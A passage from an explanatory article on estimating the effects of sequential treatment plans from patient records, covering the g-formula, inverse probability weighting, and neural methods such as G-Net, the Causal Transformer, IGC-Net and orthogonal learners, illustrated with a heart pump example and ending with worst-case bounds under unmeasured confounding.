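E[Y(a1, a2)] = E[Y(a1, a2) | a1]

This line relies on the assumption of no unmeasured confounding for the first setting. Patients who received a1 therefore have the same average potential outcome as everyone else, so we can average over them alone. Positivity ensures that such patients exist.

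= sum over L of E[Y(a1, a2) | a1, L] × P(L | a1)

This needs no assumption, because a group's average is the average of its subgroups' averages, weighted by subgroup size. The weights here are the shares of stable and unstable patients after a1.

= sum over L of E[Y(a1, a2) | a1, L, a2] × P(L | a1)

This line assumes no unmeasured confounding for the second setting, which means that among patients with the same first setting and state, those who went on to a2 are no different from the rest. Positivity must now also hold in each state that can follow a1.

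= sum over L of E[Y | a1, L, a2] × P(L | a1)

The last step uses the consistency assumption. These patients received a1 and then a2, so their recorded outcome is their potential outcome under the plan. The final line is the g-formula for two steps, and an analyst can calculate every quantity in it from the records.

In the pump example, 80 percent of patients are stable after a high start, so high-high gives

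0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 76

and low-low gives

0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 55 = 63.

The difference is 13 mmHg. The same calculation gives 71 mmHg for high-low and 68 mmHg for low-high. Changing the second setting from low to high adds 5 mmHg, whatever the first setting was. Changing the first from low to high adds 8 mmHg, because it raises the share of stable patients by 40 percentage points and a stable patient's MAP is 20 mmHg higher. The comparison that held stability fixed included only the 5 mmHg from the second setting.

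For Hernán and Robins's HIV patients the formula gives an average score of 60 under both plans, hence no effect, as it should.

The formula also shows where a gap in the data matters. If the clinicians had raised the pump for every unstable patient, no unstable patient would have had a low second setting. There would then be no patients behind the 55 in the calculation for low-low, and we could not estimate the outcome of that plan from the records. We could still estimate the outcome of the reactive rule "start low, and go to high if the patient becomes unstable", which is 0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 60 = 66, because that rule never gives an unstable patient a low second setting.

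Longer plans need one more factor for each step. The formula multiplies the average outcome given all settings and states by the chance of each state given the settings and states before it, then sums over every possible sequence of states. Hernán and Robins suggest reading this as a simulation that draws the patient's next state, imposes the plan's next setting, draws the state after that, and continues to the end of the plan. An individual what-if prediction also conditions every term on the patient's history at ten o'clock, so the simulation starts from patients like this one. Real patients have far more than two possible states, so analysts estimate the terms with regression models or neural networks instead of counting.

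A prediction for a whole plan can be correct even if some parts of it have no causal meaning. Hernán and Robins give an example in which the first setting and the next measured CD4 count share a cause, a scheduled clinic visit that the database doesn't record, so the count differs between treated and untreated patients partly because of the visit. The g-formula still gives the right average for a fixed plan, provided the visit affects the outcome only through the treatment. It fails for a rule that reacts to the CD4 count, because that requires knowing what counts patients would have under the first setting, and the visit distorts the estimate. A model can therefore predict the result of "hold P4" correctly but be wrong about "go to P4 and return to P6 if the reading drops".

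### Weighting patients instead

Inverse probability weighting gets the same answer by leaving the states as they are and weighting each patient by the inverse of their chance of receiving the settings they received. *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernán and Brumback, 2000) explains the weight as the number of copies made of each patient. A patient who had a one-in-four chance of the treatment they got stands for four people, themselves and three similar patients who got something else.

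In the pump example, the chance of a high first setting is 0.5. A stable patient then has a 0.25 chance of a high second setting, which makes 0.125 for the plan and a weight of 8. An unstable patient has a chance of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and a weight of 2.67. The hundred stable patients with high-high become 800, and the 75 unstable ones become 200:

(800 × 80 + 200 × 60) / 1,000 = 76.

For low-low, the 150 stable patients each have a weight of 2.67 and count as 400, the 75 unstable patients each have a weight of 8 and count as 600, and the weighted mean is 63. Each weighted group has the proportions of stable and unstable patients that its first setting would produce if staff had ignored stability when choosing the second. Robins and colleagues call the enlarged group a pseudopopulation. In it, the recorded confounders no longer influence the settings, while the average potential outcomes are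 the same as among the real patients, so a simple comparison of the two plans is valid.

The weighted result matches the g-formula by algebra. The share of all patients who have a1, then L, then a2 is P(a1) × P(L | a1) × P(a2 | a1, L). Multiplying this by the weight, 1 / [P(a1) × P(a2 | a1, L)], leaves only P(L | a1), the factor in the g-formula. Hernán and Robins stress that the two numbers would match even if all three assumptions were false, so their agreement is no evidence for the assumptions.

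The g-formula and weighting can give different results when analysts have to estimate the terms with models, because the g-formula needs models of how states and outcomes develop and weighting needs a model of how clinicians choose settings. Hernán and Robins recommend calculating both, since a large difference means that at least one of the models is wrong. According to Feng and colleagues, forward simulation typically accumulates small errors over a long plan, and weights typically become very large where some settings were unlikely.

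To reduce large weights, Robins and colleagues multiply each weight by the probability of receiving the same settings, calculated without regard to the patient's state. Among patients whose first setting is high, 35 percent have a high second setting, so the stable patients' weight falls from 8 to 0.35 / 0.25 = 1.4 and the unstable patients' from 2.67 to 0.47. The mean is still 76. These stabilized weights help most when an analyst fits one curve across many doses or plans, and Hernán and Robins note that they don't work for reactive rules.

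Weighting does not help when patients in some state are certain to have one setting. Robins and colleagues give the example of a study of chemical exposure at work, and advise against weighting there. Anyone off work has no chance of exposure, so there are no exposed workers in that state to give more weight to.

### Assumptions hidden in the timing

The formulas assume that the state came before the setting and the setting before the outcome. Records don't always preserve this order. Many studies divide them into steps of an hour or more and keep one number per variable for each step, so a single row may contain both a cause and its effect.

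Suppose a patient's MAP is 55 mmHg at ten o'clock. At twenty past, staff raise the pump from P6 to P8, and the pressure rises to 67 and stays there. The row for that hour shows P8 and a mean MAP of 63, and the row for the next hour shows 67. An analysis that treats 63 as the patient's MAP when staff made the change will compare this patient with others who had a MAP of 63 and stayed at P6. If those patients stay at 63, P8 appears to add 4 mmHg. It really added 12 if this patient would otherwise have stayed at 55. The 63 already includes 8 of those 12 mmHg, so adjusting for it removes most of the benefit, just as holding stability fixed did.

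The setting can also change before the pressure does. If staff lower the pump level at 10:05 and the patient's mean arterial pressure drops over the next half hour, the hourly row shows a low pump level next to a low pressure. An analyst who assumes the pressure came first could wrongly conclude that staff reduced support for a patient whose pressure was already low. The hourly data can't distinguish the two cases, so the analyst has to check the times of the original entries.

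Hernán and Robins consider it harmless to divide time into steps as long as the steps are as short as the data require. For HIV patients who see a doctor once a month or less, a month is short enough. For patients on a heart pump, whose staff may react within minutes, an hour is too long. With the ten-second steps of Sun and colleagues, a drop in pressure and the reaction to it are unlikely to fall in the same row. This is more likely in the data of Tumay and colleagues, which have one value every ten minutes. But shorter steps can produce very large weights, because every step counts as a decision, including the decision to change nothing. If patients keep to a plan with a probability of 0.9 at each of 90 steps, a patient who follows it throughout has a weight of about 13,000.

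Staff also choose when to take some measurements. An Impella console logs pressure continuously, but staff have to order lactate tests and ultrasound scans, and they order more for patients who worry them. Feng and colleagues therefore count the timing of measurements as part of the process that produced the data, alongside the disease and the treatment.

The simplest consequence is a distorted average. Suppose a ward takes blood pressure with a cuff, and in one shift 50 stable patients with a MAP of 80 get one reading each, while 50 unstable patients with a MAP of 55 get five each. The mean across patients is 67.5, but the mean across readings is 59.2, and a model trained on the readings learns from five unstable examples for every stable one.

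The timing of measurements can also affect the comparison between settings. After lowering a pump's setting, a careful nurse checks more often. More checks catch more brief dips, so the lowest recorded pressure will look worse at P4 than at P6 even if dips are equally common at both. Between checks, the last recorded value may be out of date. If a patient looks worse and staff raise the support before anyone takes a new reading, the record still shows the old, reassuring value and omits the reason for the change. The patient's unrecorded change is then an unmeasured confounder, even though the variable is in the database.

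Feng and colleagues describe a correction called inverse-intensity weighting, which applies the idea of copies to measurements. It weights each reading in inverse proportion to how often staff measured patients like that one. In the cuff example, each reading from an unstable patient would count as one fifth of a reading, and the mean would return to 67.5. The correction works only if the recorded history explains why staff measured when they did. This is the assumption of no unmeasured confounding, applied to the decision to measure.

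A pump's log ends when the patient recovers and the pump comes out, moves to another hospital, or dies, so the patients still in the data on the third day are a selected group. For patients who drop out of a study before its end, Robins and colleagues treat staying in the data as one more treatment at every step. They also give each remaining patient a weight based on the chance of having remained, so that those patients stand in for similar ones who left. The plan then becomes "follow these settings and stay under observation", and the three assumptions have to hold for both parts. This makes sense for a transfer, where the patient still has a MAP that the study doesn't record, but much less sense for a death, after which there is no MAP to record.

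## How do models compute the answer from records?

Counting patients is enough when everyone is either stable or unstable, but real histories require fitted models. Since 2018 researchers have mostly used neural networks. Recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, process the history one step at a time and keep a running summary, while transformers process all the steps together. *A Review of Deep Learning for Individualized Treatment Effect Estimation* (2026) covers more than 30 such methods.

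The methods differ mainly in how they handle treatment-confounder feedback. Some weight the patients, some use the g-formula, some learn a balanced representation, and orthogonal learners combine weighting with the g-formula.

### Weighting the patients

In 2018 Bryan Lim, Ahmed Alaa and Mihaela van der Schaar introduced the recurrent marginal structural network, which builds inverse probability weighting into a recurrent network. The older marginal structural model is a simple regression fitted to weighted patients. *A Perspective on Individualized Treatment Effects Estimation from Time-series Health Data* (Ghosheh, Gögl and Zhu, 2024) describes the two main parts of the recurrent version. One network estimates how likely each recorded setting was, which gives the weights. The other predicts the outcome of a sequence of settings, and during training each patient's squared error is multiplied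 by that patient's weight.

Written as a formula, the stabilized weight for a plan of several steps is

SW = product over the steps of P(setting | earlier settings) / P(setting | full history)

If staff ignored the patient's condition, the numerator and denominator would be equal and every weight would be 1. A patient whose setting was unusual for their condition gets a weight above 1. In the pump example, the prediction with the smallest weighted squared error for the high-high group is 76 mmHg, which is the right answer. Training without weights would give 71.4 mmHg.

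For a new patient, the prediction network takes the history and the proposed plan and returns the expected outcomes. The weights only correct the training data, so the network doesn't use them here.

The weight is a product with one factor for each step of the plan, so errors compound over long plans. If the first network estimates every probability in the denominator 10 percent too low, the weight is 11 percent too large after one step and 2.9 times its correct value after ten. Even correct weights grow large over a long plan, so a few patients can dominate the training.

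Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Overlap-Weighted Orthogonal Meta-Learner for Treatment Effect Estimation Over Time*, tested weighting on real intensive care measurements with simulated treatments and outcomes. Its root mean squared error was 0.66 at a horizon of two steps, 0.94 at three and 5.23 at four. At four steps, the standard deviation across five training runs was 6.55, so some runs were far worse than others. Many analysts cap the largest weights. Hess and colleagues object that a cap adds a bias of unknown size, since choosing the right cap would require outcomes that nobody observed.

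### Simulating forward or regressing backward

G-Net, which Rui Li and colleagues published in 2021, applies the g-formula by simulation. An LSTM learns the distribution of a patient's next measurements, given the history and the current setting. The model then simulates the patient under the plan many times, drawing each step's measurements from this distribution. It averages the final MAP across these simulations to get its prediction.

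One trained simulator can simulate any plan, including reactive rules such as "return to P6 if MAP falls below 65", because it also simulates the MAP values that the rule depends on. The spread of outcomes across runs shows how likely a bad outcome is.

Errors can accumulate in this method because each simulated value becomes an input to the next. If a model understates a fall in MAP by 0.1 mmHg at every ten-second step and nothing corrects it, the prediction is 9 mmHg too high after 15 minutes. *An Empirical Examination of Balancing Strategy for Counterfactual Estimation on Time Series* (Huang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) tested G-Net on simulated cancer patients, using either their full history or only a short stretch of it. With the shorter history, the one-step error hardly changed (from 0.87 to 0.90), but the two-step error rose from 0.98 to 6.06. The two-step prediction is the first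 that relies on simulated values.

The simulator also has to learn much more than the question requires. The pump model of Sun and colleagues uses six signals besides the P-level and predicts 90 steps ahead. To predict the final MAP by forward simulation, a simulator would need the joint distribution of 534 future values, which are the six signals at each of the 89 steps before the last.

Backward regression gets the same answer from the g-formula without simulation. For the high-high plan, it first averages the final MAP of patients whose second setting was high, which gives 80 for stable patients and 60 for unstable ones. It then goes back to the first decision and assigns each of the 500 patients who started high the average for their state, whatever second setting they actually had. With 400 patients at 80 and 100 at 60, the mean is 76. The recorded patients already have the right proportions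 of stable and unstable states after a high start, so no model has to reproduce them.

*IGC-Net for conditional average potential outcome estimation over time* predicts the outcome under a treatment plan using a transformer with a separate output layer for each step of the plan. Training alternates between two operations. First, the output layers predict the outcome under the plan for every patient at every later step. Then each layer learns to match the next layer's prediction, and the last layer learns from the recorded outcome. The predictions are poor early in training and improve from the last step backward.

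To find out where the gain came from, the developers replaced or removed parts of the method. The results stayed competitive with an LSTM instead of the transformer, but were clearly worse when they trained the same transformer directly on recorded outcomes, without the filled-in values.

Errors still accumulate in backward regression, because a mistake at the last step becomes part of the training target for the step before. IGC-Net, which uses this method, was more accurate than G-Net at every horizon in its developers' tests on simulated outcomes for 3,000 intensive care patients. But both models' errors about doubled between two steps and six, from 0.24 to 0.48 for IGC-Net and from 0.54 to 1.11 for G-Net.

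IGC-Net is less flexible because it must be trained again for each different sequence of later treatment settings. Its training algorithm takes the plan as an input, but at prediction time the network receives only the patient's history and the plan's first setting. The later settings therefore influence the answer only through training.

### Balanced representations

The Counterfactual Recurrent Network, which Ioana Bica and colleagues published in 2020, is designed to remove the link between a patient's condition and the choice of setting. An LSTM encoder turns the patient's history into a summary, called a representation. A classifier network is trained to predict the next setting from this summary, and an output network predicts the next outcome from the summary and the setting.

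The classifier trains to guess as well as it can. The encoder trains to minimize

outcome error − λ × classifier error

so it gains by making the outcome easy to predict and the setting hard to guess. The number λ controls how much the second goal counts. In practice a layer between the two networks reverses the sign of the classifier's training signal before it reaches the encoder.

The Causal Transformer (2022) replaces the LSTM with three linked transformers, which read past outcomes, past settings and other measurements. Its encoder is trained to make the classifier's guesses uniform. With nine pump levels, the penalty is the average of −log p over the levels, where p is the probability the classifier gives each level. It is 2.2 if every level gets 1/9, and 4.1 if one level gets 92 percent and the others get 1 percent each.

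To predict a new patient's outcomes, both models summarize the patient's history, add the first proposed setting and predict the next outcome. They feed this prediction back in with the second setting, and repeat until the end of the plan. Neither model uses the patient's other future measurements, which are unavailable.

Balancing is meant to help because a network predicts poorly for kinds of patients who were rare at a given setting in its training data. If most patients at P8 are unstable, the network can fit the few stable ones badly with little increase in training loss, and then predict badly when someone asks about P8 for a stable patient. If the summaries have the same distribution at every level, the output network has been trained at P8 on the kind of summary it will receive for that question.

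In *CAETC*, Nguyen, Robles-Granda and Varshney (2026) prove a bound on a model's error for a choice between two settings. The model's error on the recorded settings plus its error on the alternatives is at most the sum of two terms. The first is its error on the patients who actually received each setting, which can be measured from the records. The second grows with the difference between the two groups' summaries, which balancing reduces. The proof requires an invertible summary, meaning that the patient's history could be reconstructed from it.

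The thousand patients from earlier show why invertibility matters. Their setting depended only on stability, so a summary that doesn't reveal the setting must leave stability out. The model can then only compare 65 mmHg at the high setting with 75 at the low one, so perfect balancing again gives the effect the wrong sign. An invertible summary keeps stability, but then the classifier can guess the setting from it. Perfect balance and invertibility are possible together only if the history doesn't influence the choice of setting, in which case there is no confounding to remove. Real models fall somewhere in between, depending on λ.

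*Enhancing Counterfactual Estimation* (2025) makes a related objection about past settings. The next setting is often closely related to the past ones, so a summary that hides it tends to lose them too. A patient on a heart pump may stay at P6 for hours, so the last level usually predicts the next one. But the last level is also essential for interpreting the blood pressure, because a MAP of 75 at P2 indicates a much stronger heart than the same MAP at P8. The paper instead proposes weights that make the patient's state and the next setting unrelated without deleting anything from the summary.

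According to *IGC-Net for conditional average potential outcome estimation over time*, when a plan has several steps, the Counterfactual Recurrent Network and the Causal Transformer estimate the average outcome among patients with this history who happened to follow the plan, rather than the average if all patients with this history followed it. For high-high the first average is 71.4 and the second is 76, and more data would not remove the difference. The objection doesn't apply to single-step plans, where the two averages are the same. The three researchers who developed the Causal Transformer, Valentyn Melnychuk, Dennis Frauen and Stefan Feuerriegel, also helped develop IGC-Net, which gives the criticism some authority.

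*Causal Contrastive Learning for Counterfactual Regression Over Time*, by El Bouchattaoui, Tami and colleagues, defends balancing provided the patient's history can be recovered from the summary. The method splits each history at a random point and trains the network to recognize which later part belongs to which earlier part. This forces the summary to keep detail, which answers the objection about lost information. But for plans with several steps, the method uses the same average among patients who followed the plan, so the problem of later decisions remains.

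### Does balancing help in practice?

Huang and colleagues trained the Causal Transformer and the Counterfactual Recurrent Network with and without balancing. They used a simulator of tumour growth in which a parameter, γ, sets how strongly the patient's condition influences treatment. At γ = 1, balancing made almost no difference to the error five steps ahead (0.83 with it and 0.81 without for the Causal Transformer). At γ = 10, the Causal Transformer's error was 7.49 with balancing and 5.08 without, and the Counterfactual Recurrent Network's was 7.33 with and 7.73 without. The standard deviation between runs was between 1.7 and 3.2, so these figures give no clear evidence that balancing helps and only weak evidence that it does harm.

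Huang and colleagues also ran a test that should have favoured balancing. They trained the models on strongly confounded data (γ = 10) and tested them where treatment depended only weakly on the patient's condition (γ = 1). Five steps ahead, the Causal Transformer's error was 3.60 with balancing and 1.26 without, and the Counterfactual Recurrent Network's was 2.13 and 1.63. These results don't support the paper's description of the differences at low γ as small. The Causal Transformer's error also varied by about 4 between runs with balancing, compared with 0.14 without.

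They then checked whether balancing had removed information by training another network to reconstruct the patient's measurements from the summary. At γ = 10, this network learned to do so from the unbalanced summary but not from the balanced one. In plots, the summaries of the different treatment groups looked no more alike with balancing than without it. Balancing had therefore removed information without making the groups' summaries much more similar.

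Nguyen and colleagues responded by keeping the balancing and adding a second task, in which their model, CAETC, reconstructs the current setting, outcome and other measurements from the summary. To apply a proposed setting, CAETC multiplies and shifts each value in the summary by amounts learned for that setting. Earlier models appended the setting to a long list of numbers, where its effect could easily be lost.

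On simulated outcomes for intensive care patients, CAETC with an LSTM had an average error of 0.535 over ten steps, compared with 0.554 for a plain LSTM without balancing, 0.578 for the Counterfactual Recurrent Network and 0.684 for the Causal Transformer. CAETC's error was about 3 percent lower than that of the plain LSTM, which beat both older balanced models, as in the tests of Huang and colleagues. In a strongly confounded test, removing the balancing from a version of CAETC raised its error from 8.89 to 9.43, but this difference was smaller than the variation between runs, which ranged from 0.6 to 1.6. Much of CAETC's gain may come from its reconstruction task and its new way of applying the treatment setting.

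Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Synergizing Deconfounding and Temporal Generalization for Time-Series Counterfactual Outcome Estimation*, cluster patients without regard to treatment and then align the matching clusters across treatments, instead of aligning whole treatment groups. If the clusters separated stable from unstable patients, the method would compare stable patients at the high setting with stable patients at the low one, and it would not need to erase information about stability. They also replace some inputs with random noise during training, so that the model relies more on lasting patterns in the history than on the latest reading. They report that each technique improves the estimates and that using both works best.

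The most accurate approach depends on how strong the confounding is. In the 2024 tests of Huang and colleagues, where γ sets the strength of confounding, the Causal Transformer without balancing had an error of 0.70 at γ = 1 and two steps ahead, compared with 0.98 for G-Net and 1.05 for the weighted recurrent network. At γ = 10, a marginal structural model with no neural network had the lowest error, 2.04, while the unbalanced Causal Transformer had 4.34. Weighting and simulation add errors of their own, so they improve accuracy only when there is a lot of confounding to remove.

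More recent figures come from *IGC-Net for conditional average potential outcome estimation over time*, again for simulated tumours two steps ahead. Even the lowest γ here means strong confounding. The table shows the mean error and standard deviation over five runs:

| Method | Approach | γ = 10 | γ = 15 | γ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent marginal structural network | Weighting | 3.34 ± 0.20 | 4.22 ± 0.40 | 4.62 ± 0.51 |
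| G-Net | Forward simulation | 3.51 ± 0.37 | 3.94 ± 0.26 | 4.24 ± 0.45 |
| G-Transformer | Forward simulation | 5.42 ± 1.67 | 5.81 ± 1.88 | 6.00 ± 1.89 |
| IGC-Net | Backward regression | 3.13 ± 0.22 | 3.49 ± 0.30 | 3.71 ± 0.27 |
| Counterfactual Recurrent Network | Balancing | 4.05 ± 0.55 | 4.84 ± 0.95 | 4.80 ± 0.70 |
| Causal Transformer | Balancing | 3.44 ± 0.73 | 3.87 ± 0.65 | 4.49 ± 0.94 |
| TE-CDE | Balancing, in continuous time | 4.08 ± 0.54 | 4.67 ± 0.65 | 4.72 ± 0.45 |

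IGC-Net has the lowest error at every γ, and its lead grows as γ increases. The recurrent marginal structural network has an error close to IGC-Net's at the smallest γ, but its error rises the most as γ increases. The other methods are often within one standard deviation of each other. Using the g-formula does not guarantee accuracy, since G-Transformer, the forward simulator of Xiong and colleagues, has the largest errors in the table.

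The tumour test is also easy for weighting and simulation methods, because it has a short horizon and no measurements besides the tumour. In a test with 25 vital signs and predictions up to six steps ahead, the Causal Transformer beat G-Net, G-Transformer and the weighted network at every horizon, despite estimating the wrong average. With a few thousand patients, the random error of a correct but demanding method can exceed the bias of a simpler one.

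Rankings also differ between research groups. The Causal Transformer beat the Counterfactual Recurrent Network in tests by IGC-Net's developers but lost to it in an intensive care simulation by Nguyen and colleagues. Each group was also testing its own method, which ranked first.

### Orthogonal learners

With weighting, an error in the model of how staff choose settings (the choice model) passes directly into the answer, and with backward regression an error in the outcome model does. Doubly robust methods fit both models and use each to correct the other. For one decision, they assign each patient the value

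m + (Y − m) / π if the patient received the setting, and m otherwise,

where m is the outcome model's prediction for this patient, Y is the recorded outcome and π is the estimated chance of receiving the setting.

The 500 unstable patients from the first pump example show how the correction works. Their true MAP at the high setting is 60, and 80 percent of them received it. Suppose the outcome model predicts 64, and the choice model estimates the chance at 64 percent. The outcome model alone is off by 4. Weighting alone gives 400 × 60 / 0.64 / 500 = 75, which is off by 15. The doubly robust method corrects the prediction of 64 for each of the 400 treated patients by (60 − 64) / 0.64 = −6.25. Spread over all 500 patients this makes −5, so the estimate is 59, which is off by 1. The four combinations of right and wrong models give these estimates:

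| | Outcome model right (60) | Outcome model wrong (64) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice model right (80%) | 60 | 60 |
| Choice model wrong (64%) | 60 | 59 |

The estimate is correct if either the choice model, which sets the weights, or the outcome model is correct. If both are wrong, the remaining error is the product of their errors. For example, if the weights are 25 percent too large and the outcome model is 4 mmHg too high, the remaining error is 1 mmHg. Halving both errors would reduce it to a quarter of that. But the benefit depends on the errors being small. If the true chance of a setting is 5 percent and the choice model estimates 1 percent, the weights are five times too large, and the same 4 mmHg error in the outcome model becomes an error of 16 mmHg.

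For a plan with several steps, the method adds a correction at each step, using the product of the weights up to that point. A final network then learns to predict the corrected values from the history at the time of the decision, and this network alone makes the prediction for a new patient. Statisticians call such a learner orthogonal if small errors in the choice and outcome models have no first-order effect on what the final network learns. Hess and colleagues fit the choice and outcome models on one part of the data and the final network on another.

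Garriga and colleagues prove the corresponding result for plans in *ORTHOGEN*. The final model's squared error has two parts. One comes from fitting that model. The other is the square of a sum, over the steps, of the choice model's error times the outcome model's error. If both errors are inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of patients, their product is inversely proportional to the square root. With 10,000 patients, two errors of about 0.1 give a product of about 0.01.

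Dividing by small probabilities remains a problem. In the intensive care simulation of Hess and colleagues, the ordinary doubly robust learner had an error of 0.04 at a horizon of two steps, compared with 0.12 for backward regression. At four steps, its error was 1.57, compared with 0.40 for backward regression. Their own learner gives more weight in training to patients who had a reasonable chance of receiving both of the plans it compares. Its error at four steps was 0.17.

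They also varied how likely patients were to receive each of the two plans, using the same kind of transformer for every method. From the easiest to the hardest setting, the error rose from 0.09 to 0.47 for weighting, from 0.06 to 0.20 for the doubly robust learner, and from 0.03 to 0.08 for the overlap-weighted learner. It stayed at about 0.1 for backward regression. A network that adjusted only for the history at the time of prediction had the largest error in the easiest setting, 0.17, which rose to 0.25 in the hardest. The overlap-weighted learner also did best with few data, although its error tripled from 0.06 to 0.18 when training samples fell from 8,000 to 2,000.

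OrthoGen predicts the whole distribution of outcomes. It works backward like IGC-Net, but passes random draws instead of averages from one step to the next. In the pump example, the model for the last step would draw a final MAP near 80 for each of the 400 stable patients who started high and near 60 for each of the 100 unstable ones. The model for the first step learns from these 500 draws, so its distribution for high-high has one peak near 80 and a smaller one near 60. OrthoGen then uses the doubly robust correction to train a final model, which generates outcomes for a new patient.

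Garriga and colleagues tested each method with two kinds of generative model. A normalizing flow transforms a simple distribution into a complicated one through reversible steps, and a diffusion model turns random noise into samples by gradually removing the noise. They scored each method by the distance between the predicted and true distributions. On data simulated from patients in intensive care, OrthoGen had the lowest distance at every horizon with both kinds of model. On fully synthetic data with diffusion models, its advantage over plain backward drawing grew with the horizon, and at five steps its distance was 0.383, compared with 0.612 for plain backward drawing.

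With normalizing flows, OrthoGen fell behind plain backward drawing at long horizons. At five steps, OrthoGen scored 0.401 and plain backward drawing 0.344 (lower is better), although the paper describes OrthoGen as consistently better beyond one step. The product of weights is the likely reason, since pure weighting had its worst result with flows at that horizon, 0.518. An orthogonal learner reduces the harm from errors in the fitted models, but it still needs enough patients to have followed something like the plan.

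### Nine levels and uneven time steps

Most of these methods were tested on treatments that are either on or off. The published versions of IGC-Net and the overlap-weighted learner accept only such treatments, and OrthoGen's choice model is a yes-or-no classifier. But some treatments have more than two settings, such as a heart pump with nine levels or a drip whose rate can vary continuously.

One solution is to treat the levels as separate categories. The choice model then gives nine probabilities instead of one, and CAETC learns a separate set of multipliers and shifts for each level. But this encoding leaves out the order of the levels, such as P5 lying between P4 and P6, and the network has few examples to learn from at levels that staff rarely use.

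Alternatively, a model can treat the setting as a number, so that its prediction for one patient also draws on records from patients at nearby levels. CAETC can calculate its multipliers and shifts from the dose. *Enhancing Counterfactual Estimation* mentions another design, VCNet, in which the prediction network's parameters change continuously with the dose. Treating the setting as a number works well only if the response changes smoothly between doses.

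The probability of any exact infusion rate is zero because the dose is continuous, so analysts calculate weights from the probability density instead. This is the height of the curve that describes which rates staff would probably choose. The weights depend heavily on the shape of that curve. Under a bell curve, a rate four standard deviations from the expected one has a density about 3,000 times lower than the expected rate. If staff choose such rates more often than the bell curve implies, the patients who received them get far too much weight.

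More levels also mean many more plans, and IGC-Net would need a separate training run for each sequence of later settings. Forward simulators and balanced models take the whole plan as an input at prediction time, so a clinician could compare many plans with one trained model. Being able to compare plans this way may matter more at the bedside than a somewhat smaller error on a single plan.

Most of the methods also assume equal time steps, such as the hourly averages in the intensive care data of Huang and colleagues. TE-CDE, which Nabeel Seedat and colleagues published in 2022, works in continuous time. It updates its summary of the patient using a differential equation driven by the measurements, so it can account for whether three minutes or three hours passed between two readings. The tumour simulations in the table have evenly spaced values, so they could not show any advantage of working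 in continuous time.

*Enhancing Counterfactual Estimation* describes another approach to irregular data, in which an algorithm searches for an explicit differential equation that fits the records. Clinicians can read the equation, and solving it gives a prediction for any moment. But the algorithm searches only the forms of equation that the researchers allowed in advance, and a patient's response may not follow any of them.

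## What if the clinicians knew something that was not recorded?

The models described so far correct only for recorded differences between patients. Staff also react to things that nobody records. A doctor sees grey skin and laboured breathing and leaves the pump at P6, although the recorded measurements would justify P4. A surgeon keeps the support high because an operation planned for the afternoon will lower the patient's blood pressure. During an emergency a nurse injects a vasopressor and nobody logs it, and an hour later a colleague lowers the pump setting because the blood pressure looks good.

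*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in sepsis. Patients often arrive at an emergency department that has no earlier record of them, so their chronic illnesses are missing from the data. Undiagnosed heart failure can delay the recognition of sepsis, and therefore the antibiotics, and it also worsens the outcome. Late antibiotics then look more harmful in the data than they are.

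### Why more records don't help

*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) proves a basic result in causal inference. If some patients did not follow a plan, even an unlimited number of records cannot determine the distribution of outcomes under that plan unless the analyst adds assumptions.

The proof constructs a second hospital that produces the same records. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients with the same history stayed at P4 for an hour and had a mean MAP of 72. The other 700 did not, but would have had a mean of 68 if they had, so the true average under the plan is 69.2. The second hospital is identical except that each of those 700 patients would have had a MAP of 45 at P4, which makes the average under the plan 53.1. Because none of them stayed at P4 for the hour, the 45 is never recorded and the two databases are the same. Any method that estimates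 the average correctly for the first hospital will therefore be wrong for the second.

Assuming no unmeasured confounding is one way to rule out the second hospital. The assumption holds, for example, if the recorded history and the setting exactly determine the next measurements, because unrecorded factors then have no further effect on them. Cornish and colleagues consider this plausible for some low-level physics and engineering, but patients with identical records respond differently to the same setting. The other approaches replace the assumption with a weaker one or with a different kind of data.

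### Worst-case bounds

The weakest assumption is that the outcome has a lowest and a highest possible value. The economist Charles Manski showed in 1990 how to use this assumption to calculate an interval. Patients who followed the plan keep their recorded outcomes. For everyone else, the analyst fills in the lowest possible value to get the lower limit and the highest possible value to get the upper limit.

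Suppose MAP always lies between 40 and 110 mmHg, and the 30 percent of patients who followed the plan had a mean of 72 mmHg. The lower limit is then 0.3 × 72 + 0.7 × 40 = 49.6 mmHg.

| Share who followed the plan | Lower limit | Upper limit | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 49.6 | 98.6 | 49 |
| 90% | 68.8 | 75.8 | 7 |

The interval's width is the range of possible outcomes, here 70 mmHg, times the share of patients who left the plan. Cornish and colleagues prove that nobody can narrow the interval without further assumptions, because for each limit, a hospital could reach it and still produce the same records.

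The interval is valid but rarely narrow enough to settle a treatment choice. With two settings, the patients missing from one group are those in the other, so the widths of the two intervals always add up to 70 mmHg. The interval for the difference between the settings is therefore 70 mmHg wide and always includes zero. Intervals for long plans are even wider. In the earlier example of a 90-step plan, only about one patient in 13,000 followed it to the end, so the interval would cover practically the full range from 40 to 110 mmHg.

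Cornish and colleagues narrow the interval by using what happened during treatment. Suppose the plan is P4 now and P4 again after 15 minutes, and 1,000 patients have the same history. Staff lower the pump to P4 for 900 of them. After 15 minutes, 600 of the 900 have a MAP above 65, and staff leave 570 of these at P4. The other 300 have a lower MAP, and staff leave only 30 of them at P4. So 600 patients followed the plan and 400 did not, which makes the interval 0.4 × 70 = 28 mmHg wide.

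The interval is narrower if we consider only patients whose MAP would be above 65 after the first 15 minutes at P4. This excludes the 300 patients whose pressure was lower but keeps the 100 who never went to P4, because they might have belonged to the group. Of these 700 patients, 570 followed the plan, so the width falls to 130/700 × 70 = 13 mmHg. But the interval now applies only to this group, and at ten o'clock nobody knows whether the patient belongs to it, so it becomes useful for that patient only after 15 minutes at P4. It is more useful for checking a simulator, because a prediction outside the interval must be wrong. Cornish and colleagues developed it for that purpose.

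### Unrecorded factors that don't last

Alvarez and Ferrando (2026), in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, assume that an unrecorded factor, such as a brief flare-up of symptoms or a faulty laboratory value, can directly influence only the current setting and the patient's next recorded state. Under this assumption, a patient who left the plan at the first step could have been in any state afterwards had they followed it, but from that state on their possible outcomes are the same as for other patients there.

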